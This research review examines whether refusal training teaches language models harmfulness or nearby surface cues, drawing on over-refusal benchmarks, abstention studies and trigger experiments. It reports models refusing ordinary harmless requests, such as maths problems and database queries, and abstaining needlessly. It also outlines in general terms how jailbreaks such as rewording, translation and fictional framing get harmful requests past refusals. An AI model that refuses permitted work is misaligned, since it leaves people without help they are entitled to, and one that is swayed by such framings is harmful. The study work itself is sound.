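# Does refusal training teach language models the intended concept or a nearby cluster of similar inputs?

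## What refusal training is meant to teach, and what it might teach instead

Developers use refusal training to teach a language model to decline some requests, and it covers two kinds of response. In a *harm refusal*, the model declines because helping would be harmful or against the developer's policy. In an *uncertainty abstention*, it says that it does not know, because it lacks the answer or the question has none. "Refusal" and "abstention" both mean a response that declines to give what the user asked for.

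Each kind of refusal has a *target property*, the property that should decide whether the model refuses. For harm refusals it is harmfulness; for uncertainty abstentions it is something like missing knowledge. Developers can't write such a property into a network directly, so they collect requests that have it, train the model to decline them, and hope that the behaviour generalises to requests they didn't collect. But the collected requests also have other features in common. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. The request is harmful because of the deception, but it also contains a polite call for help, a video to make and a product to endorse. Training the model to refuse the whole request can teach it to associate these other features with refusal too. A *cue* is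 a feature that goes with refusal in the training data but does not itself justify refusing.

A model that relies on cues will sometimes refuse an input that lacks the target property (*over-refusal*) and sometimes answer one that has it (*missed refusal*). *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates over-refusal with a question about how to kill a Python process. Programmers routinely ask this when a program is stuck, but a model that reacts to the words "kill" and "Python" will refuse.

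### How developers train refusals

*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training on example inputs paired with the desired responses. For a request x and a desired response made of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the loss

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token. When y is a refusal, every step makes refusing a little more probable after x. Developers mix in ordinary requests with ordinary answers, since a model trained on nothing but refusals would tend to decline everything. Xue and colleagues write the mixture as α times the loss on refused requests plus (1 − α) times the loss on answered ones. A small share of refusals goes a long way. Lu and colleagues combined 1,000 refusals with 20,000 ordinary pairs, and two of their three models then declined more than 90% of harmful requests, along with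 more than 20% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same request, with one marked as better. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes how to build such pairs for safety. A safe response is preferred to an unsafe one when the request is harmful, and a helpful response is preferred to a needless refusal when the request is safe. NVIDIA used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model. According to *RISA* (2026), it learns directly from the pairs with a classification objective.

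What the model learns also depends on how the training pairs are made. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that refusals written by people, to which the model assigned low probability at that stage, inflated the refusal rate, while refusals the model had generated itself did not. How far refusal spreads therefore depends partly on how the refusals are worded, not only on which requests they answer. If both responses in a pair must come from the model being trained, a model that already refuses well produces no unsafe response to use as the rejected one. For this reason, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) ended up with 5,088 pairs for harmful requests and 53,184 for benign ones.

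In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current version, which begins with a supervised stage. A model samples several responses to each request, and a judge (another language model) discards those that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. In the reinforcement stage, a judge passes responses that refuse or steer away from harmful requests and responses that answer harmless ones, and it fails responses that do the reverse. Harmful tasks outnumber harmless ones five to one. During this stage, refusal of harmful requests improved by 8.3% in relative terms, and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Merging the model with one trained for capabilities later undid more than half of the gain and nearly all of the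 loss. One would expect refusals of harmful and harmless requests to rise and fall together like this if training changes the model's general readiness to refuse at least as much as it improves the model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart.

The stages need not contribute equally. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested checkpoints released from each training stage of OLMo 3, an open model. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. In the branch trained for ordinary instruction-following, the rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% at the end, after DPO and reinforcement learning. For that model, the drop came during supervised fine-tuning, when it was trained to imitate example responses.

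### Three hypotheses and the cases that separate them

If harm and its cues mostly occur together in the training data, a model could end up in one of three conditions. On the *target hypothesis*, its refusals depend on the target property. On the *cue hypothesis*, they depend on a cue or a *cluster*, a group of inputs that lie close together in the model's internal representation. On the *disconnection hypothesis*, the model represents the target property, but its refusals do not use it. These are pure cases. A real model's refusals may depend on both intent and vocabulary, in which case the question is how much each counts.

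The general problem is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. The equivalent problem for goals is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) links it to features that predict reward only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines it, for any learning method, as keeping the abilities that the intended goal requires while pursuing a different goal.

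Crossing the target property with the cue gives four kinds of input, and the predictions differ in only two of them.

| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Target property present** | All three hypotheses predict a refusal | Target hypothesis: refusal. Cue and disconnection hypotheses: an answer, which is a missed refusal |
| **Target property absent** | Target hypothesis: an answer. Cue and disconnection hypotheses: refusal, which is an over-refusal | All three hypotheses predict an answer |

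A model can score perfectly on harmful requests that sound alarming and harmless ones that sound bland, whether it has learned to refuse harmful requests or alarming-sounding ones. Geirhos and colleagues show the same problem with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the shapes switched places, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify them by location.

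The same goes for large safety evaluations. The Beam report also uses a two-by-two table for scoring, but the table crosses harmfulness with the model's response and omits the cue. The headline figures are 88.9% of harmful requests refused or deflected and 81.5% of harmless ones answered. They are evidence about the hypotheses only to the extent that the test contains harmless requests that look harmful and harmful requests that look harmless.

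Researchers fill the off-diagonal cells in two main ways. One is the *matched pair*, two inputs that are alike in topic and wording but differ in the target property. A difference in the model's responses cannot come from what the inputs share. The other is the *jailbreak*, an input altered so that a model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. If the altered request is still harmful, a successful jailbreak is a missed refusal, but showing which cue the alteration removed takes further work.

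The cue hypothesis and the disconnection hypothesis predict the same mistakes, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model. This test also needs off-diagonal inputs, where harm appears without the cue or the cue without harm. When the two coincide, an internal signal that seems to track harm might be tracking vocabulary instead.

### Similarity is unavoidable, so the space matters

It is tempting to put the question as "does the model understand harm, or does it only match new requests to old ones?" The contrast is a poor one. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that a network trained by gradient descent (repeated small changes to its parameters that reduce the loss) makes predictions of the form

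f(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here the xᵢ are the training examples, b is the prediction before training, and K(x, xᵢ) measures the similarity between the new input x and the training example xᵢ. Two inputs are similar in this sense if the parameter changes that move the output for one also move it for the other, summed over the course of training. The model responds to both harmful and harmless requests by a weighted comparison with its training examples.

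The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Domingos notes that the weights aᵢ and the term b depend on the input x, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine (a method that predicts by applying fixed weights to similarities), and the proof assumes infinitely small steps. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) extends the theorem to steps of finite size, with an error term, and points out that the network's rate of change at each moment is what has exactly the kernel form. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct evidence for language models. It found, across 14 language tasks, that fine-tuning often behaves like a kernel method when the task is framed as predicting a missing word.

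None of this favours the cue hypothesis, because a model that understood harm perfectly would also generalise by similarity, in a space where harmful requests lie near one another and far from harmless ones. We still need to know whether the space in which a model's refusals generalise separates requests by harmfulness.

Lu and colleagues measured part of that space. To first order, training a model to refuse request x raises the probability that it refuses another request x′ in proportion to their similarity, K(x′, x). They tracked this similarity during supervised fine-tuning for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless ones that sound harmful, and 25 ordinary ones. Similarity between the first two groups was high from the start and stayed roughly level. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on the same kind of analysis, also describes the similarity term as fairly stable during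 training. This evidence suggests that ordinary fine-tuning spreads refusals according to similarities that were largely present before it began.

If so, a model with a better space should learn a better rule from the same data. Reflection AI reports a similar result from its early iterations. Using the same data and recipe, but increasing the size of the model that received safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, cut over-refusals by 48.7% in relative terms. The pass rate on harmful requests also fell by 3.1%, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model being more willing to answer any request.

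### Tools for looking inside

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token by a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* is a line in that space along which some property varies. Researchers compare two directions a and b by their *cosine similarity*, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

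The usual way to find a direction is to take the mean hidden state of one group of inputs and subtract the mean of another:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This is the *difference-in-means direction*. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed it from the hidden states at the tokens that follow the instruction, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The subtraction picks up everything that differs on average between the two groups, so if the harmful instructions also use more alarming words, r will include that difference too. A direction is called a *refusal direction* if adding it to the hidden states makes the model refuse more often.

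A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can use *steering*, which means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model writes and observing how its behaviour changes. The disconnection hypothesis predicts that a probe will read harm correctly on requests the model handles wrongly, and that steering along the harm direction will have little effect on refusals. The hypothesis is plausible because, according to *HARC* (2026), earlier work extracted a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction by reading hidden states at a different token.

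### A worked example with two axes

A two-dimensional example shows how a cue gets into a refusal rule and what removes it. The first axis measures harmful intent and the second measures alarming vocabulary. All the refused training examples are at (1, 2), harmful and alarmingly worded, and all the answered ones are at (0, 0). The difference in means is (1, 2), or (1, 2)/√5 when scaled to length 1. A request's score is its projection onto this direction. The natural threshold is 1.118, the score of the midpoint between the groups, (0.5, 1).

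The rule classifies the training examples correctly, but it fails on other requests. A harmless request with alarming words, at (0, 2), scores 1.789 and is refused, while a harmful request in plain words, at (1, 0), scores 0.447 and is answered. The rule's cosine similarity is 0.894 with the vocabulary axis and 0.447 with the intent axis, so it depends mostly on words, even though every training example was labelled correctly.

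Suppose we now add examples at (0, 2) to the answered set and at (1, 0) to the refused set, as many of each as there are originals in that set. The refused mean becomes (1, 1) and the answered mean becomes (0, 1). Their difference is (1, 0), which lies entirely along the intent axis, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Request | Position | Original data (threshold 1.118) | With added examples (threshold 0.5) |
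|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | (1, 2) | 2.236, refused | 1, refused |
| Harmless, alarming words | (0, 2) | 1.789, refused | 0, answered |
| Harmful, plain words | (1, 0) | 0.447, answered | 1, refused |
| Harmless, plain words | (0, 0) | 0, answered | 0, answered |

Developers often add only harmless requests that sound harmful. If these make up a share p of the answered examples, the direction is proportional to (1, 2(1 − p)). The over-refusal at (0, 2) then disappears once p exceeds one half, but the missed refusal at (1, 0) persists until p exceeds about 0.87.

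These exact shares are specific to the difference-in-means rule. With the original data, a classifier that maximizes the gap between the two groups would also give (1, 2)/√5, because those data don't distinguish intent from vocabulary. After one added example at (0, 2), it would give the intent axis. The example also assumes that the model has an intent axis.

### What "not knowing" means

For uncertainty abstention, the target property is itself ambiguous. "The model does not know" can mean that it would answer wrongly, that it lacks the relevant fact, or that the question has no answer.

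A model can answer correctly without knowing the answer, or answer wrongly despite having the relevant knowledge. If it guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with four options, it will be right a quarter of the time. A model that knows the relevant fact can still answer wrongly because of a calculation error. A question with a false premise, such as who won a match that never took place, has no correct answer however much the model knows. A well-informed model should point out the false premise rather than say it doesn't know.

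Training methods tend to use one of these properties as a stand-in for another. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) marked a question as "unsure" when the model had answered it wrongly, and described the result as teaching the model the limits of its knowledge. They also tested the model on unanswerable questions. Under this labeling, a lucky guess counts as knowledge and a careless mistake counts as ignorance. Whether an abstention is correct or an over-refusal also depends on which property the experimenter chooses. If a model declines a question it would have guessed correctly, that is an error when it is meant to decline only questions it would get wrong, but correct when it is meant to decline questions whose answers it doesn't know.

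## Which requests trained models refuse by mistake, and which they fail to refuse

Developers rarely publish the data they use to train refusals, so much of the evidence comes from testing trained models. These tests can still include harmless requests that contain the cue and harmful requests that lack it, the two cases where the hypotheses predict different results.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

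*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten harmless questions, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance to harmful ones. Some use a word with a second, dangerous meaning, or a violent figure of speech. Others set violence in a video game, ask for the definition of a crime, or ask for a fictional character's private details. The test also includes 200 harmful questions made by slightly editing the harmless ones, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The harmful set helps identify models that score well on the harmless set only because they answer everything.

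The researchers read every response and separated full refusals from partial ones, which mix refusing with answering. They also tested two of the models with and without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message).

| Model | Harmless questions refused: fully / partially | Harmful questions refused: fully / partially |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 38% / 21.6% | 99.5% / 0.5% |
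| Llama 2 70B without it | 14% / 15.6% | 97.5% / 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% / 0.8% | 23.5% / 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% / 9.2% | 87.5% / 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% / 2% | 97.5% / 2% |

Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut its full refusals of harmless questions by more than half, so much of its over-refusal came from the prompt or the prompt's interaction with its training. Without the prompt, Llama 2 fully refused the same share of harmful questions as GPT-4, but more than twice as many harmless ones. These models therefore differ in how well they distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones, as well as in how readily they refuse.

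Röttger and colleagues attribute the errors to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models are too sensitive to particular words. This is a version of the cue hypothesis, and some responses fit it well. For example, Llama 2 refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers, on the grounds that promoting ways of "beating someone" would be unethical.

Other responses fit it less well. With its system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that placed violence in a safe setting, although it mostly recognised the setting. Asked about killing someone in the game Call of Duty, it said it could not help with this "whether in a video game or in real life". When users asked about killing time at an airport, it first objected to the literal meaning and then gave sensible suggestions, which it could not have done if it had registered only the word "kill". These cases look more like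 the disconnection hypothesis, since the model could understand the question but still refused or objected. The video-game refusals could also reflect a policy against violent content in fiction, in which case they are mistakes only by the testers' standard.

The pairs also have a weakness as a test of whether a model recognizes harm. Killing a process and killing a person differ in topic as well as harmfulness, so a model could handle both requests correctly by treating programming vocabulary as a sign of safety.

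By 2024 XSTest was largely too easy for newer models; Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of its harmless questions properly. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model with few safety restrictions to write a larger and harder replacement. The model produced harmful prompts in ten categories, then rewrote each into five prompts meant to be harmless but easy to mistake for harmful. For instance, a prompt about killing a person could become a request to describe how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. The final dataset has 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, and 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

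Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard look-alikes. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo show the same pattern. Their refusals of the hard look-alikes fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts.

The correlation may reflect differences in the models' general readiness to refuse, but the models also differ in many other ways. A second experiment by Cui and colleagues is more direct because it keeps the model fixed. They added a system prompt telling each of four models to be both helpful and safe. All four then refused more harmful prompts and more harmless ones, but the proportion between the two increases varied considerably. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and about 55% more of the harmless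 ones, while for Mistral Large the increases were about 20% and 10%.

Refusal rates on the hard subset are weak evidence of how often users meet a needless refusal, because its prompts were selected for being refused by models. The subset may also contain a disproportionate share of mislabelled prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the rewrites were still harmful, about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote would be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that is 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard subset contains. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts than harmless ones, so unless a later check removed the harmful prompts, some of the "over-refusals" may be correct.

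### Over-refusal in the models of 2026

Developers now report that models can refuse harmful requests with less loss of helpfulness on legitimate ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and places GPT-6 Astra ahead of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the two measures combined. OpenAI ran its safety tests without the filters used in its products, so the comparison reflects the model's own behaviour. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests, with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

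The trade-off remains in some areas. On cybersecurity-related coding tests, Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless ones more often. Security requests are hard to classify by surface features because defenders and attackers ask about the same flaws in much the same words.

Users may also see refusals that the model didn't produce. Anthropic runs Claude Fable 5.1 with separate classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses, and accepts that these will block some benign ones. Such blocks are not evidence about what refusal training taught the model, but a test run through a finished product can easily count them as the model's own refusals.

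### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard explanation for the opposite error, failing to refuse harmful requests, which it calls mismatched generalisation. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, covers text in many languages, styles and formats, while safety training covers far fewer. The model can therefore follow some requests even though it has seen few or no refusals of anything like them. In models of that period, rewording a harmful request or translating it into another language could lower refusal rates, even though the request was just as harmful.

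In terms of the three hypotheses, the familiar form of a harmful request had become a cue for refusal. The explanation is also compatible with the disconnection hypothesis, since the model may recognise the harm in its new form and still answer.

How much of the gap remains in 2026 depends on the model and on how the request is changed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Such comparisons tend to favor the newer model. OpenAI writes in the system card that the fixed jailbreak prompts in its own tests came from automated attackers built to get past earlier GPT models, and warns that the older models' low scores don't represent ordinary use.

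Half of the prompts in those tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, and Astra still had high refusal rates across the evaluations. It also improved on earlier models against attackers that adapt over several turns, which OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training. So robustness training carried over to some alterations the model hadn't been trained on. That counts against the narrowest version of the cue hypothesis, on which each new form of attack would need its own training examples. But the model may still not refuse by harmfulness alone. Different attackers may leave similar traces in the text, and a model could learn to refuse whatever looks like an attack.

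OpenAI's tests of long conversations avoid that problem to some extent. They cover cases of self-harm and violence in which the user's intent typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. A model that reacts to alarming words in the latest message should do badly on them. GPT-6 Astra improved on all of these sets, although the card also includes tests with an added safeguard that gives the model warning signs from other conversations.

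Fictional framing causes both kinds of error. The security company NeuralTrust notes in its summary of Anthropic's report on Opus 5 that the model is more susceptible to harmful requests presented as fiction or role-play. XSTest found the opposite mistake in Llama 2, which refused harmless questions because they mentioned violence in games. In that paper, Röttger and colleagues suggested that developers might reasonably accept some refusals of harmless fictional requests to make it harder to pass off harmful requests as fiction. If training corrects over-refusal by teaching a model that fiction is safe, the model may still rely on the fictional framing, but as a cue to answer instead of refuse.

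### Questions that have no good answer

For uncertainty abstention, the broadest test of this kind is by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones, and groups them into six situations that call for abstention:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
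- the answer depends on personal views or experience
- the background information lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

In one example, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. An answer counts as an abstention if it says that the model doesn't know, expresses uncertainty, or points out what is missing. The main measure is recall, which is how often the model abstains on questions that call for it. A language model scores the answers, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

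The models' performance at saying "I don't know" ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical set with missing details. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average. If the models relied on a general sense of which questions can be answered, their performance would probably vary less between kinds of question, though the datasets also differ in how easy it is to notice that a question can't be answered.

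In the best-known result, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before answering, with the ordinary models they were made from. Abstention was 24% lower on average after reasoning training. It also dropped in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training emphasises. The researchers made unanswerable questions in these subjects by deleting everything before the final question in existing problems. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and solved the completed problem. Giving one of them, s1.1, more room to reason generally raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed level or got worse.

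The models often expressed doubts in their reasoning that they left out of their final answers. This is some evidence for the disconnection hypothesis, that the relevant information appears in the reasoning but the decision to answer doesn't follow it. Some of the doubt may be habit, though, because counting doubts in the reasoning as abstentions also produced more false alarms, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to keep questioning itself. Better evidence is that when a system prompt described when to abstain, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often where they should, without a significant rise in needless abstentions. They could evidently recognize many of these questions, but didn't act on that ability by default.

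The reasoning models in this comparison date from early 2025, so the 24% figure may not describe current ones. Later work has also questioned the benchmark's premise that abstaining more often on such questions shows better judgement.

### An answer option that invites abstention

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested whether models abstain needlessly. In a version revised in 2026, they gave three recent commercial models 1,000 true-or-false logic problems, all with a definite answer. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. On ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options, adding "Unknown" made little difference, and no model chose it on more than 7.4% of the questions in any dataset.

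The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with unrelated words, "Triangular" and "Cerulean". The models chose these almost as often as "Unknown", within 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers the behaviour, and argue that training may have taught the models to imitate the surface pattern of abstention.

That conclusion goes further than the replacement test supports. When a problem offers "true", "false" and a third word, the third word has only one sensible meaning, and one model's output explained the choice of "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The test rules out the word "Unknown" as the cue, but uncertainty could still be the reason for choosing the third option, whatever its name.

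The published accuracies suggest that uncertainty did influence when the models chose "Unknown". On the harder of the two logic datasets, adding that option cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's correct answers from 78.4% to 53.0%. By subtraction, its wrong answers fell from 21.6% to 4.6%. The option removed about a third of the correct answers and nearly four-fifths of the wrong ones, so the model abstained disproportionately on problems it would have got wrong. All three models also chose "Unknown" far more often on problems where it was the right answer.

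Ling and colleagues also reran the problems on which the models had abstained, this time without the third option. The models got about 66% right on average, where guessing would give 50%. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share k of these problems and guesses on the rest. Then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66

and k is 0.32. On this simple assumption, about a third of the abstentions were needless and the other two-thirds covered guesses.

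When asked to explain their needless abstentions, the models answered in at least 94.6% of cases that the problem had no definite answer, although every problem had one. Ling and colleagues suggest that training examples don't distinguish questions that can't be answered from questions the model can't work out. If both kinds of example end in the same response, training does little to teach the model the difference.

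The models' written reasoning also supports this. Ling and colleagues used a separate classifier to extract the conclusion from it, and in 40.6% of the needless abstentions the reasoning had reached the correct answer before the model chose "Unknown". The classifier was unreliable, since it failed to recover the correct answer from 34.4% of the reasoning texts even without the "Unknown" option. But adding the option raised that figure only to 37.0%, while the models' accuracy dropped from 79.4% to 59.5%, so most of the loss seems to occur between the reasoning and the final choice. AbstentionBench found the opposite problem, in which models expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of their answers.

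### From an error to its cause

Röttger and colleagues guessed that Llama 2's safety training may have caused its errors by including words like "killing" mostly in harmful requests and rarely in harmless figures of speech. They couldn't check because Meta had not published the data. The responses alone aren't enough to identify the cause either. When a model refuses a question about killing someone in a video game, it might be reacting to the verb, the request for instructions, the mention of a victim, or some combination that no one has tested.

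Comparing a model before and after a stage of training gives better evidence of what caused its behaviour. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with Tülu 3, an open model series with a version released after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation improved abstention in most situations, but supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced it on questions with missing background information. They suspect that the training data contained few such questions. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, then lowered abstention. Ling and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 models. The tuned versions chose "Unknown" more often than the base versions at the smaller sizes, but this difference largely disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters.

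These comparisons show the stage at which the behaviour changed. But each stage used a large mixture of examples, and neither study varied one feature of that mixture while keeping the rest the same.

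## Experiments that trace refusals to cues in the training data

Three studies come closer to isolating a cause, because the researchers knew which requests their models had learned to refuse. They could look for features the refused examples shared, put those features into harmless requests, and count the refusals. Two of the groups also changed the training examples and measured the effect on refusals.

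### The harmless remainder of a harmful request

Xue and colleagues use the term *refusal trigger* for what is left of a harmful training request once the harm is removed. To make the triggers, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful request and then rewrite the request, changing only what was needed to remove the harm. They then checked whether GPT-4o would answer the rewritten request, and repeated the process if it didn't. For example, a request for how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office became a request for how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office "legally and securely".

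The trigger is not a pure remainder, since GPT-4o added the words about legality. If anything, those words should make a refusal less likely.

The researchers then had GPT-4o reword each trigger in three ways, with a paraphrase, a looser version that may drop one detail, and a still looser one that may drop several. The loosest version of the example omits the filing cabinet and is about obtaining documents safely from an office environment. They tested two models before and after supervised fine-tuning, which weighted refused examples at 0.2 and answered ones at 0.8. One was a version of Llama 3 that someone had already altered to refuse very little. The other was the ordinary chat version of Llama 2, which they trained on refusals that follow a short compliant opening.

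| Harmless request | Llama 3 refusals: before / after | Llama 2 refusals: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.63% / 71.37% | 22.18% / 66.94% |
| Paraphrase | 3.23% / 70.56% | 16.63% / 66.13% |
| One detail may go | 3.21% / 64.26% | 14.86% / 62.25% |
| Several details may go | 2.01% / 45.38% | 3.21% / 31.73% |

Both models learned to refuse most of the triggers, and they refused fewer as the wording became less similar to the original. The cue hypothesis predicts this pattern for harmless requests that contain the cue.

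The Llama 2 column suggests that refusals also decline because rewording removes suspicious details along with similarity to the training data. Before this training, Llama 2 already refused 22.18% of the triggers but only 3.21% of the loosest rewordings. It had not yet seen these particular refusals, so the triggers must have seemed more suspicious to begin with. The Llama 3 results are easier to interpret because that model refused almost none of the requests beforehand.

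### Distance from the triggers

Xue and colleagues also looked for the effect in the hidden states. They trained Llama 2 on refusals alone and gave it everyday requests from Koala, a collection of user dialogues. For each request, they found the most similar triggers by comparing hidden states at the last token, using cosine similarity averaged over layers 15 onward. Refused requests were closer to the triggers than answered requests were, both for the nearest 5 triggers and for the nearest 20.

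This fits the idea that refusals spread to a cluster around the training examples, but the researchers measured similarity inside the trained model, just before it responds. If preparing to refuse changes the hidden state in a similar way each time, any two requests the model is about to refuse will look alike, whatever they are about. Similarities measured before training would not have this problem. Probes can have a related problem if they learn the phrasing of the harmful examples instead of the harm.

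### A remedy made from the same requests

If triggers cause over-refusal, training the model to answer harmless requests built from them should reduce it. Xue and colleagues kept the harmful examples the same and varied the answered ones, using either Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 instructions with responses, or 248 harmless requests built from the triggers. The table gives results for the altered Llama 3 after supervised fine-tuning and, in separate runs, after reinforcement learning.

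| | Before training | Fine-tuning: generic / matched | Reinforcement learning: generic / matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests refused** | | | |
| Everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57.22% / 21.11% | 6.67% / 4.44% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.75% / 0.99% | 0% / 0% |
| Database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% / 5.4% | 2.1% / 1.3% |
| Hard look-alikes (OR-Bench) | 16.83% | 99.85% / 59.21% | 98.48% / 57.09% |
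| **Harmful requests answered** | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.71% | 1.36% / 7.95% | 8.22% / 25.33% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0% / 2.12% | 0.30% / 9.70% |

The 248 matched examples did far better than the 22,000 generic ones on harmless requests, but they left the model somewhat less safe. After fine-tuning, the model answered 7.95% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests instead of 1.36%. After reinforcement learning, it answered a quarter of them, about three times as many as with the generic examples. In the fine-tuning results, the model also still refused more requests in every harmless set than it had before training, although Xue and colleagues write that the matched examples brought refusals below the baseline.

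They identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method misses refusals worded differently, counts evasive or garbled replies to harmful requests as answers, and can mistake a helpful reply that opens with an apology for a refusal. Such errors can't easily explain the large differences on the harmless sets, but differences of a few points in the last two rows are weaker evidence.

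Refusals depended heavily on how closely the answered examples resembled the harmful requests. When the researchers built these examples from rewordings that could drop one detail, refusals on Koala rose from 21.11% to 54.56%, almost as high as with Alpaca. This is a surprisingly large increase for a small change in wording, but some of it may be chance because the paper gives only one figure for each setting.

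The matched examples could also have taught the model a new cue. GPT-4o made them by removing the explicitly harmful words, so those words are often the main difference between a refused training request and its answered counterpart. A model could learn to refuse based on words like "steal" and "break into". It would then answer the triggers, but it would still refuse harmless requests that contain such words and answer harmful ones that don't. The model still refuses more than half of the hard look-alikes in OR-Bench, which is at least consistent with this explanation.

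### Why would a model refuse school maths?

The maths result is hard to explain by similarity to the triggers. GSM8K's word problems for schoolchildren have little to do with filing cabinets or fake testimonials, yet the model trained with generic examples refused 95.75% of them, a higher rate than for the triggers themselves in the earlier experiment. It also refused 99.1% of the database queries. Xue and colleagues point out that "inject", "drop" and "execute" are ordinary words in database work but alarming elsewhere. That might explain why the model refused the database queries, but school maths has no such vocabulary.

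Perhaps the model had learned to refuse by default and to answer only inputs that resembled the Alpaca examples it was trained to answer. This would explain why it refused maths problems more often than the triggers, since the maths problems may have been less similar to anything in Alpaca.

But maths refusals fell to 0.99% with the matched set, even though requests like the filing-cabinet one wouldn't teach a model to do arithmetic. This counts against the simple form of the explanation. The matched set was about ninety times smaller than Alpaca and much narrower, so it should have left more kinds of request unlike the answered examples, and maths refusals should have stayed high.

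A third possibility is that the model learned to tell the two datasets apart. The safety examples and the Alpaca examples came from different sources and probably also differed in length, phrasing and layout. Any of these differences would have been enough to separate the refused examples from the answered ones, and maths problems may have looked more like the refused ones. In the matched set, the answered requests resemble the refused ones in style, so a model can no longer separate them that way. This would explain both why the model refused maths problems and why it stopped. Xue and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but one could test it by rewriting the Alpaca requests in the style of the harmful ones and training again.

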